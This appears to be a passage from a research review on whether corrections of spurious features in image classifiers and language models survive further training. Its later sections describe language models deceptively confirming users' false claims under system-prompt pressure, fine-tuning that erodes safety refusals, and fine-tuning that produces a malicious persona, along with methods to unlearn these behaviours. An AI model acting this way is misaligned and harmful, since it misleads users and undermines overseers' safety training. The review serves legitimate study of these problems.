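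None of these experiments removed the weights or counterexamples after the correction and then continued training. Zhang and colleagues measured sensitivity directly after the update, and Bender and colleagues tested networks trained with the generated images.

Enouen and Galhotra's ordinary retraining comes closest, but it follows the removal of concepts, not a correction by CBDebug. In PIP-Net, it lowered accuracy on the worst cell from 74.4 to 72.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 55.0 to 53.3 per cent on MetaShift, differences small enough to be chance. The change in concepts is more informative. After users had removed background concepts from a Post-hoc CBM, ordinary retraining brought "water" and "bamboo" into its top five concepts for the two classes, where the original model had used "lake" and "forest". Judged by their names, these are substitutes for the removed concepts, but if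 the spurious feature is the background itself, the result is closer to relapse.

Corrections made with CBDebug or counterexamples should weaken in the same way, because the changed data removed the cue's advantage and training on the original data restores it. Keeping a few counterexamples in a much larger dataset gives little protection. If they make up 1 per cent of the later data, the weight on the spurious cue in the two-weight model still rises to 0.85.

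Zhang and colleagues' first phase supports this expectation. Before they exposed the network to markers, it had trained only on clean images and hardly responded to the marker. In their wider set of runs, ten epochs with marked automobiles lowered accuracy on unmarked ones by about 12 percentage points, and twenty epochs lowered it by 28. A corrected network starts out more sensitive to the marker than that clean network was, and there is no obvious reason why it would be less affected by the same training. It might relapse more slowly, though, if the correction has improved its valid features.

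Counterexamples are easy to pass on because they are ordinary labelled images and work with any training code. CBDebug's weights are harder to maintain. If new images arrive, someone has to estimate how strongly each one activates the marked concepts, which a successfully corrected PIP-Net may no longer have. Enouen and Galhotra's corrected network, for example, had replaced both of its bamboo concepts with features of birds. Anyone who wants to weight new data the same way therefore has to keep the uncorrected model too.

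## Later data with new or changing spurious features

Bontempelli and colleagues forbade part-prototypes on branches and sky, then found one on the sea. They had no comparison network, so they could not tell whether the correction had caused the switch. Datasets with two planted cues make such a comparison possible.

### Correcting one of two cues

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built such a dataset, UrbanCars, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the car type 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Both cues match in 90.25 per cent of the pictures, and neither matches in 0.25 per cent.

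They then trained ResNet-50 networks with methods that need cue labels, but supplied labels for only one of the two cues. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from pictures in the usual mix to pictures where one or both cues mislead. Group DRO concentrates training on the combination of class and cue with the highest loss.

| Method | Labelled cue | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
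|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Discarding images to balance the data | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Retraining the last layer | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Discarding images to balance the data | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Retraining the last layer | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

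In every row, the network became less sensitive to the labelled cue but did worse when the other cue was misleading. Last-layer retraining had the smallest side effect, and it is the only one of the three methods that corrects a network after ordinary training. The other two acted from the start of training, so their rows show prevention. When Li and colleagues gave group DRO the labels for both cues, all three drops were smaller than with ordinary training.

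Yet accuracy also improved in every row when both cues misled the network. Adding a second spurious input to the two-weight model shows how both results can occur together. Each spurious input, A and B, matches the label in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the other. Training then gives each spurious input a weight of 0.35 and the valid input a weight of 0.30. If the weight on A is forced to zero, the weight on B rises to 0.51 and the valid weight to 0.43. The table gives the model's output for an example with the label +1 and no noise, so a positive output is correct.

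| Corrected cues | Only B misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| A | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Before the correction, cue A cancelled the error from cue B, so correcting A made the model get the example wrong. The weights on B and the valid input grew by the same factor, so B gained no influence relative to the valid input. A network can therefore appear to have switched from one cue to another when it was using both all along. The network may have already been using the sea before the correction, or it may have learned to use it during the later rounds.

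Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a general version of this result for linear classifiers. The correction consists of editing the training examples so that some of the cues appear at random. If a feature agrees with the label in a share *p* of the training data, its strength is *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With logistic loss, the trained classifier is right about an example whose valid feature is intact exactly when

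$$s_{\text{valid}} + \sum_{\text{cues that match}} s_j - \sum_{\text{cues that mislead}} s_j > 0$$

Both sums cover only the uncorrected cues. Correcting a cue removes its term, which lowers the total for examples where the cue matched and raises it for examples where the cue misled. The total is lowest when all uncorrected cues mislead, and each correction raises this minimum. Not every cue has to be corrected, because once the valid feature outweighs all the remaining cues together, no combination of them can cause an error.

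The pattern also appeared in photographs of birds with two planted cues, a background and a watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst combination was 66.5 per cent with no correction, 93.4 or 85.8 per cent with one cue randomised, depending on the cue, and 98.2 per cent with both randomised. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to formulate the theorems, draft the proofs, and design and run the experiments. The algebra is easy to check by hand, but the experiments come from one single-author preprint.

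Cues are also harder to find when there are many of them. In a set of cat and dog pictures with eight planted cues, Alavi randomised one cue at a time and counted how many predictions changed. In three of five runs this test found nothing, because the other seven cues kept the predictions the same. Measuring how much the class scores changed revealed all eight. A test that adds the blue square to pictures of other birds should therefore record the scores as well as the predictions.

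Faulty counterexamples can also strengthen a cue that nobody has corrected. Suppose an edit meant to replace only the background also replaces the bird, and the image keeps its old label. The label no longer matches the bird but still matches the watermark, so the watermark becomes the better predictor of the label. When Alavi randomised only the background and 5 per cent of the edits contained this mistake, accuracy on the worst combination fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent.

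### Cues that nobody planted

The evidence from natural cues is weaker. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all test images lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of such a network, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary retraining and by 36 points after retraining on images with altered textures. But ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so this difference is just three images.

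The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, and another classifier weights the layers for each image. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no cue labels for individual images, but someone has to know which kinds of cue to alter.

Automatic searches for the cue had trouble because the network learned the two cues at different times. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly and then gives more weight to the images it got wrong. After one epoch, the network's answers mostly followed the background, and the method reduced the drop for misleading backgrounds to 8.1 points but raised it for misleading objects to 13.3. With two epochs of initial training, the drops were 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects. A person who inspects the network only once, early in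 training, might miss a cue in the same way.

Later work has not settled how cues interact. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing transformers' reliance on several cues. It raises the possibility that a network relies less on a strong cue when a weak one is also present, but describes the effects of such interactions as unknown. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises the usual tests of corrections because they check only whether a model avoids known cues, not whether it uses relevant features instead.

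### When each dataset has its own cue

In those experiments, all the cues were present from the start. In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the cue changes from one dataset to the next. They imagine a biologist whose classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. To correct this, the biologist asks colleagues for pictures of animals with and without snow and continues training on these. But the colleague who supplies the huskies has put a watermark on every picture, so the new data introduce another spurious cue.

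To study changing spurious features, Busch and colleagues generated ConCon, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with four objects each. The network has to decide whether a scene contains both a sphere and a small cube. It learns from three datasets in turn, called tasks, each with its own spurious cue: a blue object in task 1, a metal object in task 2 and a large object in task 3.

Let *g* stand for the true rule and *cₜ* for the cue of task *t*. All positive images of a task satisfy both *g* and *cₜ*, and all negative images satisfy neither, so either one is enough to solve the task. The two versions of the collection differ in where the cues of other tasks may appear:

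| Version | Positive images of task *t* | Negative images of task *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | *g* and *cₜ*, but no other cue | not *g*, and no cue at all |
| Strict | *g* and *cₜ*; other cues at random | not *g* and not *cₜ*; other cues at random |

The next table applies the rule "positive if the scene contains anything blue, metal or large" to four scenes. Under this rule, any one of the cues from the network's training data is enough for a positive label.

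| Scene | Correct answer | Where it can occur in training | Answer of the any-cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rubber sphere, small rubber cube, two small metal cylinders, none of them blue | Positive | Task 2, both versions | Positive |
| Four small green rubber cylinders | Negative | Every task, both versions | Negative |
| Large blue rubber sphere, three small rubber cylinders | Negative | Task 2, strict version only | Positive (wrong) |
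| Four large blue metal cylinders | Negative | Nowhere | Positive (wrong) |

In the disjoint version, the any-cue rule makes no errors in training, because every positive image contains a cue and no negative image does. In neutral images, the cues appear at random. If each object's colour, material and size are random, fewer than one scene in a hundred lacks all three cues, so the rule labels nearly every image positive and is right about half the time. Training on all three tasks at once doesn't help, because the rule fits them together as well as it fits them separately.

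The strict version rules this out with scenes like the third one. It contains blue and large objects, yet it is a negative image in task 2. A rule *r* that solves all three strict tasks has to satisfy

$$g\wedge(c_1\vee c_2\vee c_3)\;\Rightarrow\; r\;\Rightarrow\; g\vee(c_1\wedge c_2\wedge c_3)$$

*r* must accept every scene that satisfies the true rule and contains at least one cue. It may wrongly accept a scene only if all three cues are present. The true rule meets these conditions, and so does "the true rule, or all three cues together", because scenes like the fourth one never appear in training. This second rule would misclassify more than a third of the neutral negative images. But it contains the true rule as a part and is more complicated, so Busch and colleagues expected a network trained on all three strict tasks at once to learn the true rule.

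### What replaying old data achieved

Busch and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the tasks in sequence with several continual learning methods, including elastic weight consolidation, which protects important weights. The replay methods store 100 old images out of 6,000 per task. Experience replay mixes them into later training, and dark experience replay also stores the network's outputs for them. GDumb trains a new network on the stored images alone. FROMP uses stored images to keep the network's outputs stable. BGS, by Lee and colleagues, stores images balanced by class and cue and retrains the last layer on them. Unlimited replay keeps all old data and continues training on everything so far, while joint training uses all three tasks from the start.

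The table gives accuracy in per cent after the last task. "Task 1" means new test images from that task with its cue, and "neutral" means images with random cues.

| Training | Disjoint, task 1 | Disjoint, neutral | Strict, task 1 | Strict, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | 50.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 50.1 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| FROMP | 99.2 | 50.2 | 67.8 | 51.1 |
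| Experience replay | 100.0 | 50.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| Dark experience replay | 99.2 | 50.2 | 52.8 | 49.1 |
| BGS | 95.1 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| GDumb | 63.6 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 50.4 |
| Unlimited replay | 100.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Joint training | 100.0 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 95.7 |

A network trained directly on neutral images reached 97.0 per cent accuracy, so ResNet-18 can learn the true rule. In the disjoint version, most replay methods prevented forgetting almost completely, but the answers they preserved were based on the cues, and no method did better than chance on neutral images. After the later tasks, the networks classified almost all neutral images as positive, as the any-cue rule would.

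The strict version shows that the order of training matters too. Joint training nearly matched the network trained on neutral images, even though each of its three tasks had a perfect cue. Unlimited replay scored 23 points lower than joint training, although by the last task it was using the same data. Both ran for 50 epochs on the full collection, so the main difference is that the replay network started this phase with weights learned on two tasks it could solve using their cues. Busch and colleagues call this insidious continual confounding, because the harm appears only when the tasks come one after another.

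However, part of the gap is ordinary overfitting. The network with unlimited replay ended with 99.7 per cent accuracy on its training images but only 86 to 91 per cent on new images from the same three tasks. It may have kept its cue-based rules and memorised the training images that contradicted them. A second model, which extracts the properties of each object before classifying the scene, showed almost no gap, with 69.9 per cent accuracy after unlimited replay and 70.8 per cent after joint training, though it reached only 80.3 per cent when trained on neutral images. The evidence for an effect of order therefore comes mainly from one architecture in one artificial setting.

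The replay experiments also tested nothing between storing 100 images and storing all of them. With 100, the network saw few scenes that contradicted its latest cue, and experience replay couldn't even maintain accuracy on task 1.

### Reliance that passes between tasks

A cue learned from one dataset can also affect predictions on another where it was unrelated to the class. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, measured this with pairs of tasks. In their main experiment, each task consists of ten classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. In a biased task, up to 99 per cent of the training images in half the classes are grey, and the same share in the other half are in colour. In an unbiased task, every class has equal numbers of grey and colour images.

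To measure reliance on colour, the researchers took the test images the network classified correctly, switched each one between colour and grey, and calculated the share it then got wrong. They also used portraits, where gender was a cue for whether a person is young, and ImageNet classes with the carton watermark.

A network trained on a biased task and then an unbiased one relied more on colour in the second task than a network whose first task was also unbiased. Lee and colleagues call this forward transfer. Plain fine-tuning was enough to produce it for colour and the watermark, but not for gender in portraits. Most methods that protect old knowledge made the effect worse.

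In backward transfer, the network first learns an unbiased task, then a biased one, and afterwards relies more on colour when classifying images from the first task. This can happen without further training on the first task, because the tasks have separate output layers but share the layers below. If colour separates the classes of the second task, training makes the shared layers respond more strongly to colour. The old output layer then receives different vectors for the colour and grey versions of the same picture. A comparison of the internal vectors supports this explanation, as the vectors for the two versions became less alike when the second task was more biased.

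How much reliance on spurious features passes forward or backward between tasks depends on the balance between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (acquiring new ones). Lee and colleagues measured this balance as the average fall in accuracy on old tasks minus intransigence, which is how far accuracy on each new task stays below that of plain fine-tuning. When they varied each method's settings, more stability increased forward transfer and more plasticity increased backward transfer, so adjusting the balance to reduce one increases the other.

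PackNet has no backward transfer by design. It reserves a separate set of weights for each task and freezes them afterwards, so later training can't change the network's answers on an earlier task. This also prevents a later correction from repairing an earlier task. In addition, the method needs to know which task each test image belongs to.

Backward transfer was harder to see for the watermark. Adding the watermark made the network misclassify 29.4 per cent of the first task's images whether or not the second task included cartons. Lee and colleagues argue that transfer occurred but was hidden by the network's general tendency to choose recently learned classes. When the second task included cartons, 5.7 per cent of the images moved to the carton class, compared with an average of 2.4 per cent for the other nine new classes. This is some evidence of transfer, though weaker than the 5.7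 per cent alone suggests.

The effects lasted and added up in longer sequences. If the first of ten tasks was biased, the network still relied more on colour in the tenth, even though the other nine were unbiased. Reliance in an unbiased fifth task increased with the number of biased tasks before it. Effects from different cues also accumulated. In portraits, a task biased by gender followed by one biased by smiling increased reliance on both cues in an unbiased third task.

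### Correcting after several tasks

Lee and colleagues also trained a network on an unbiased task and then a biased one, and tried to correct it by retraining with group DRO. This reduced its reliance on colour in the second task, but accuracy on the first fell sharply, which shows that a correction can damage valid features learned from earlier data.

BGS, their attempt to avoid this damage, fills its balanced memory while the network learns the tasks and retrains the output layers only after the last task. The table shows the results for ten tasks with varying amounts of colour bias and a memory of 2,000 images. "Colour errors" is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after the switch between colour and grey.

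| Method | Accuracy, without → with BGS | Colour errors, without → with BGS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.5 → 47.4 | 52.0 → 30.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 35.6 → 49.3 | 46.7 → 28.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 59.6 → 66.9 | 28.0 → 16.8 |
| Experience replay | 60.8 → 65.0 | 25.5 → 17.6 |
| PackNet | 47.5 → 49.4 | 34.0 → 29.2 |

Plain fine-tuning became much more accurate at least partly because it gained access to old images, which it otherwise lacks. Experience replay already had 2,000 of them, so it is a fairer comparison, and BGS removed a little under a third of its colour errors. PackNet's high error rate shows that preventing backward transfer leaves each task with its own cue. On portraits, BGS narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women by 4 to 7 points with the larger memory. For elastic weight consolidation, the difference was smaller than the variation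 between runs.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the layers below may remain biased and that the method needs a cue label for every image it might store. It also needs images that contradict the cue, and even their most biased tasks had 1 per cent of these. In ConCon, every positive image has its task's cue and no negative image does, so BGS cannot balance a task's own cue. This probably explains why it reached only 49.5 per cent on the strict version.

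### Keeping a correction as new data arrive

Preserving a network's old outputs protects a correction only if those outputs were based on valid features. In the disjoint version of ConCon, a network could produce the correct output for every old example without having learned anything about spheres and cubes.

Replaying old images can even undo a correction if the stored auklet photographs still contain blue squares, so the memory should hold counterexamples instead. It also helps to store images in which possible future cues are uninformative, such as watermarked pictures spread across all species. In the strict version of ConCon, scenes of this kind made the true rule the simplest joint solution.

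If all the old data are available, training a new network on the old and new data together may work better than continuing to train the old network, as it did for ResNet-18 in the strict version. This joint training has no advantage if the datasets resemble the disjoint version, where it failed as completely as the other methods.

The forgetting loss does not protect against a cue that is missing from the forbidden set. In the two-weight model, suppose the spurious weight is permanently fixed at zero, the valid weight is 0.8, and later data contain a new cue that always matches the label. The gradient on the new cue's weight is −0.4, the same as for the old cue when the person released it. As with relapse, the pull towards the new cue is weaker if the valid feature leaves less error. A correction therefore gives some protection against cues nobody has seen yet if it helps the network learn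 the auklet's bill well, but not if it only blocks the square.

ConCon would be a good dataset for measuring this protection. One could forbid blue during task 1, check on neutral images that the network has learned about spheres and cubes, and then train it on task 2 without forbidding metal. If accuracy on neutral images fell towards 50 per cent, someone would have to inspect the network again after every new dataset, however well the first correction had worked.

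## Corrections in language models under further fine-tuning

Language models, like image classifiers, can rely on spurious features. A hate-speech classifier may flag the harmless "I am a Muslim" because the word "Muslim" is common in the hateful posts it trained on, and a chatbot may confirm a false claim because the user believes it. The gradient argument also applies to language models, so further training can restore a model's reliance on a spurious feature after correction if using that feature would still lower the loss.

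Cutting out the cue and storing it is harder in text, though. All blue squares look alike, so ProtoPDebug needed only one cut-out per colour, but a user can state the same opinion in too many ways for a forbidden set to hold them all. Even when the cue is a single word, deleting it from the fine-tuning data may not remove the bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) deleted all mentions of identity terms such as "gay" from the comments on which they fine-tuned a toxicity classifier. Across these terms, the classifier's bias after the deletion still correlated at 0.93 with its bias without it. They suspect that the underlying language model had already learned from its pre-training text how people use these words.

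Companies often fine-tune a developer's model on their own data, usually without the examples and code the developer used to correct it.

### Bias corrections before a new task

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether a correction survives further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on one dataset while reducing its bias. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on other data with an ordinary loss.

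For hate speech, they reduced the bias with a penalty that resembles the forgetting loss:

$$\ell + \alpha \sum_{w} \lVert \varphi(w,x)\rVert^2$$

Here *φ(w, x)* is the change in the prediction for text *x* from deleting the word *w*, and the sum covers the words in *x* that are on a list of identity terms. The penalty did not work for gender bias, which a short word list cannot capture, so they trained a second classifier to predict the gender from the model's internal vectors, and trained the model to make that classifier fail.

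Jin and colleagues measured the bias with 77,000 template sentences that mention identity terms. They took the difference between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, then added up these differences. The table shows the resulting gap for two collections of posts, from the websites Gab and Stormfront.

| First dataset → later dataset | Later training only, no correction | Both trainings, no correction | Correction in the first training only | Correction in the later training |
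|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Extra training on similar posts narrows the gap even without a correction, so the fairest baseline is the column for models that went through both rounds of training uncorrected. When all the posts came from Gab, the early correction achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement expected from a correction during the later round. When the two rounds used different collections of posts, the early correction's benefit was smaller than the variation between runs.

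The benefit almost disappeared on test posts from the later Gab data, where the gap was 34.3 with the early correction, 37.4 without it and 18.7 with a correction in the later training. Jin and colleagues consider this kind of measure less reliable because it uses far fewer sentences than the templates provide.

These figures compare finished models, so they do not show how much of the correction the later training undid. But Jin and colleagues also tracked *φ* during that training, and it stayed small throughout in the corrected model. They explain this by the balance at the end of the first training, when the gradients of the penalty and the ordinary loss cancel, as in the two-weight model. The gradient of *φ* was small in the corrected model, so the ordinary loss pushed the model only weakly towards the cue once the penalty was dropped. This suggests that the model had learned to do the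 task without relying much on the identity terms.

Freezing everything except the new classification layer did not reliably preserve the correction. It lowered the template gap from 12.2 to 7.8 when the model moved from Stormfront to Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 in the other direction. Accuracy on tweets in African American English fell from 81.2 to 64.8 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on simple spurious correlations.

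Steed and colleagues were more pessimistic about early corrections. In one task, a classifier predicted occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they removed stereotyped directions from RoBERTa's word vectors, which reduced the model's preference for "he" or "she" in sentences about particular jobs. After fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the original biography used "he". Even a model without any pre-training had much the same disparities.

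The fine-tuning data explained most of the bias. Where the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10 per cent higher, the classifier's success rate on them relative to "he" biographies was 6.5 per cent higher. Yet balancing the pronouns within each occupation barely reduced the bias, probably because the biographies still differed in other ways correlated with gender.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, and Steed and colleagues write that their results tend to support those of Jin and colleagues. The two groups also used different kinds of correction. Jin and colleagues trained the model to do a similar task without the cue, so it could strengthen its valid features. Steed and colleagues changed the word vectors without teaching the model another way to do the task, and the later data then reintroduced the same correlations. Measurement may also account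 for some of the disagreement. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a thesis from Edinburgh, finds that small differences in metrics have produced contradictory results throughout this field.

### A pull back towards pre-training

Developers also fine-tune language models to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that later fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can make a model refuse these requests less often, though the effect is smaller than with examples designed to cause it. The two-weight model does not obviously predict this, because harmless data do not seem to train a language model to answer harmful requests.

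Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training, a property they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a compressor of its training data. Let *D*₁ be the pre-training data, *D*₂ the much smaller set used to correct the model, and *l* the amount of new data relative to *D*₂. If *γ* measures how poorly the model compresses a dataset, then

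$$\frac{d\gamma_{2}}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{1}}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol Θ means "proportional up to constant factors". If the pre-training dataset is 10,000 times larger than the correction dataset, training on new data therefore damages the fit to the correction data roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring much further.

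However, the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training, on which relapse depends. Another weak point, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that the data follow a particular statistical distribution.

They support the theory with two kinds of experiment. In the first kind, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning and collected each snapshot's answers to new prompts. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier snapshot on the later one's answers. This held in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, although in the closest comparison the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier answers were more predictable and so easier for any model to learn.

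In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

This result is weak evidence for a general pull towards pre-training, because the later data directly trained the opposite behaviour. Ordinary gradient descent on negative reviews would make a model more negative even without such a pull. A better test would use later data that favour neither tone, such as recipes, and check whether the reviews drift back to the pre-trained model's tone. If they did, a corrected cue could return even when the new data do not favour it.

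Reversion may also depend on which examples the new data contain. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and reports that most of the reversion comes from those with large gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the targets.

### Lost access to surviving knowledge

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, offer a different explanation for sudden losses. They call forgetting "spurious" when a model performs worse on an old task but still has the knowledge the task requires. They argue that the model has lost "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

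To separate the two, they invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. A model first learned statements about 100,000 of these people, then learned to answer questions about them. Next it trained on questions about 20,000 people absent from its earlier training. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

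Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model could succeed only if it still had the facts. It scored nearly 100 per cent when retrained after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96 per cent when retrained at the end of that training.

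In this experiment, the first training steps on the new task changed the weights in nearly the same directions as training on the old task had, and largely undid the effect of that earlier training. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent, while the other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22 per cent. Even with those layers fixed, the model still answered more than half of the old questions incorrectly.

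Training a model to disregard a user's opinion teaches it no new facts, so the correction may be as fragile as task alignment. It could vanish in the first few steps of later training and return after a few reminders. The model's old reliance on the user's opinion could also survive beneath the correction, as Jain and colleagues found for the ability to count a letter. Both possibilities are extrapolations, because Zheng and colleagues' controlled experiment measured factual recall.

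*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes the fragility to task alignment being shallow, meaning that it mostly affects the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer and so is easy both to lose and to restore. The paper recommends training that maintains the alignment over about 10 to 20 tokens.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* in which forgetting partly reversed. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new biographies. When the new facts overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly. When they overlapped only with B, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the same new facts continued, and then slowly declined.

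A small model of memory explains the collapse. Each fact has an internal vector, and the inputs that call up different facts have a share α in common. Training on new facts then moves the vector *h* of every old fact by approximately

$$\dot h_{\text{old}} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta_{\text{new}}$$

where δ̄ is the average error gradient on the new facts. Because all the old vectors move in the same direction, they keep their positions relative to one another, but the output layer now favours the kind of answer that the new facts require. The model also normalises the length of its vectors, so a large common shift leaves less room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in their way too, and training reverses it. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating, and these cause the lasting decline.

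Subtracting the common shift from a transformer trained on synthetic data eliminated the collapse, which is strong evidence for this mechanism in that setting. The experiments concern facts, but if spurious features behave similarly, one that seems to disappear early in fine-tuning could reappear later in the same run, even though nothing in the new data rewards it. In that case, a single test after a few hundred steps would be misleading.

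### Unlearning deference to a false claim

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (September 2026), Tang and Khanna tried directly to remove models' reliance on a user's opinion. They used two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Both often answered a neutral question correctly but confirmed a user's wrong answer when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) made agreement the goal.

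Since there is no patch to cut out, Tang and Khanna stored pairs of situations. Each pair contains the same question with and without pressure to agree with the user, along with the model's answers. They kept such a pair only if the model answered correctly without the pressure and repeated the user's false claim under it. A smaller group of pairs came from prompts that pressed the model to misstate facts. Together, the pairs serve as the forbidden set.

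The simplest effective correction, counterfactual distillation, trained the model to give its own neutral answer under pressure. This removed most of the false answers, but the model also began to ignore the system prompt in general. The problem resembles barring an image classifier from using snow as a cue for any class because it is a bad cue for "wolf". A system prompt may contain pressure to flatter the user, but it may also contain legitimate instructions, such as to avoid commas or keep a surprise secret.

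The paper's own method, PACT, adds a sentence to the model's reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it. PACT also trains on examples of legitimate instructions, which correspond to the valid set. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the DeepSeek model and the second is for QwQ.

| Model | Deceptive answers under pressure | Secrets kept, of 30 | System-prompt instructions followed |
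|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 50.4% / 66.6% | 28 / 27 | 82.4% / 94.2% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% / 0.7% | 2 / 2 | 54.8% / 74.8% |
| PACT | 2.5% / 1.0% | 25 / 28 | 81.4% / 93.6% |

Even PACT made QwQ less likely to accept correct suggestions. A user's suggestion is useful evidence when the model cannot answer a question on its own. On such questions, QwQ's agreement with correct suggestions fell from 82 to 30 per cent, while its agreement with false ones fell from 58 to 4 per cent. The model cannot distinguish between the two, so a correction that stops it from following false suggestions also makes it reject some correct ones.

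Tang and Khanna then trained each model for 100 more steps on its own honest answers to related neutral questions. The share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent for QwQ and from 4.9 to 5.8 per cent for the DeepSeek model. The starting values match those for counterfactual distillation, so the test probably did not cover PACT. The increases amount to three more false answers out of 273 for QwQ and one more out of 103 for the DeepSeek model. The uncorrected models gave such answers to 71.1 and 63.1 per cent of the questions, respectively. Retraining aimed at restoring the old behaviour, however, can undo the correction quickly.

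This is one of the few direct measurements of a correction before and after ordinary further training, but the test was easy to pass. The later training questions contained no user opinions, so the model could not lower its loss by relying on them. The targets were the model's own answers, which it could already predict well, so the updates were probably small. Tang and Khanna also ran this further training only once for each corrected model, so the result may vary between runs.

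A harder test would train the corrected model further on conversations in which users state an opinion and are usually right. Agreeing with them would then help to predict the answers, especially on questions the model cannot answer alone. This would push the model back towards agreeing with users, just as training again on photographs with blue squares pushes a part-prototype network back towards relying on the squares. Tang and Khanna's probes suggest that their corrected models still detect the pressure to agree and counteract it in the late layers, so the model would not have to learn the cue from scratch.

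### Cues that fine-tuning itself introduces

A language model can also pick up a spurious feature during the later fine-tuning. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to collecting all the examples with a prompt that asked for deliberately hidden flaws, so that the model learned a malicious persona along with the code.

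Their method, GRASP, does not require anyone to name the unwanted trait in advance. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, a technique that learns a small update to each of a set of weight matrices.
2. Find the strongest component of each update, described by an output direction *u* and an input direction *v*.
3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again from the start, subtracting this component from every gradient *g*:

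$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

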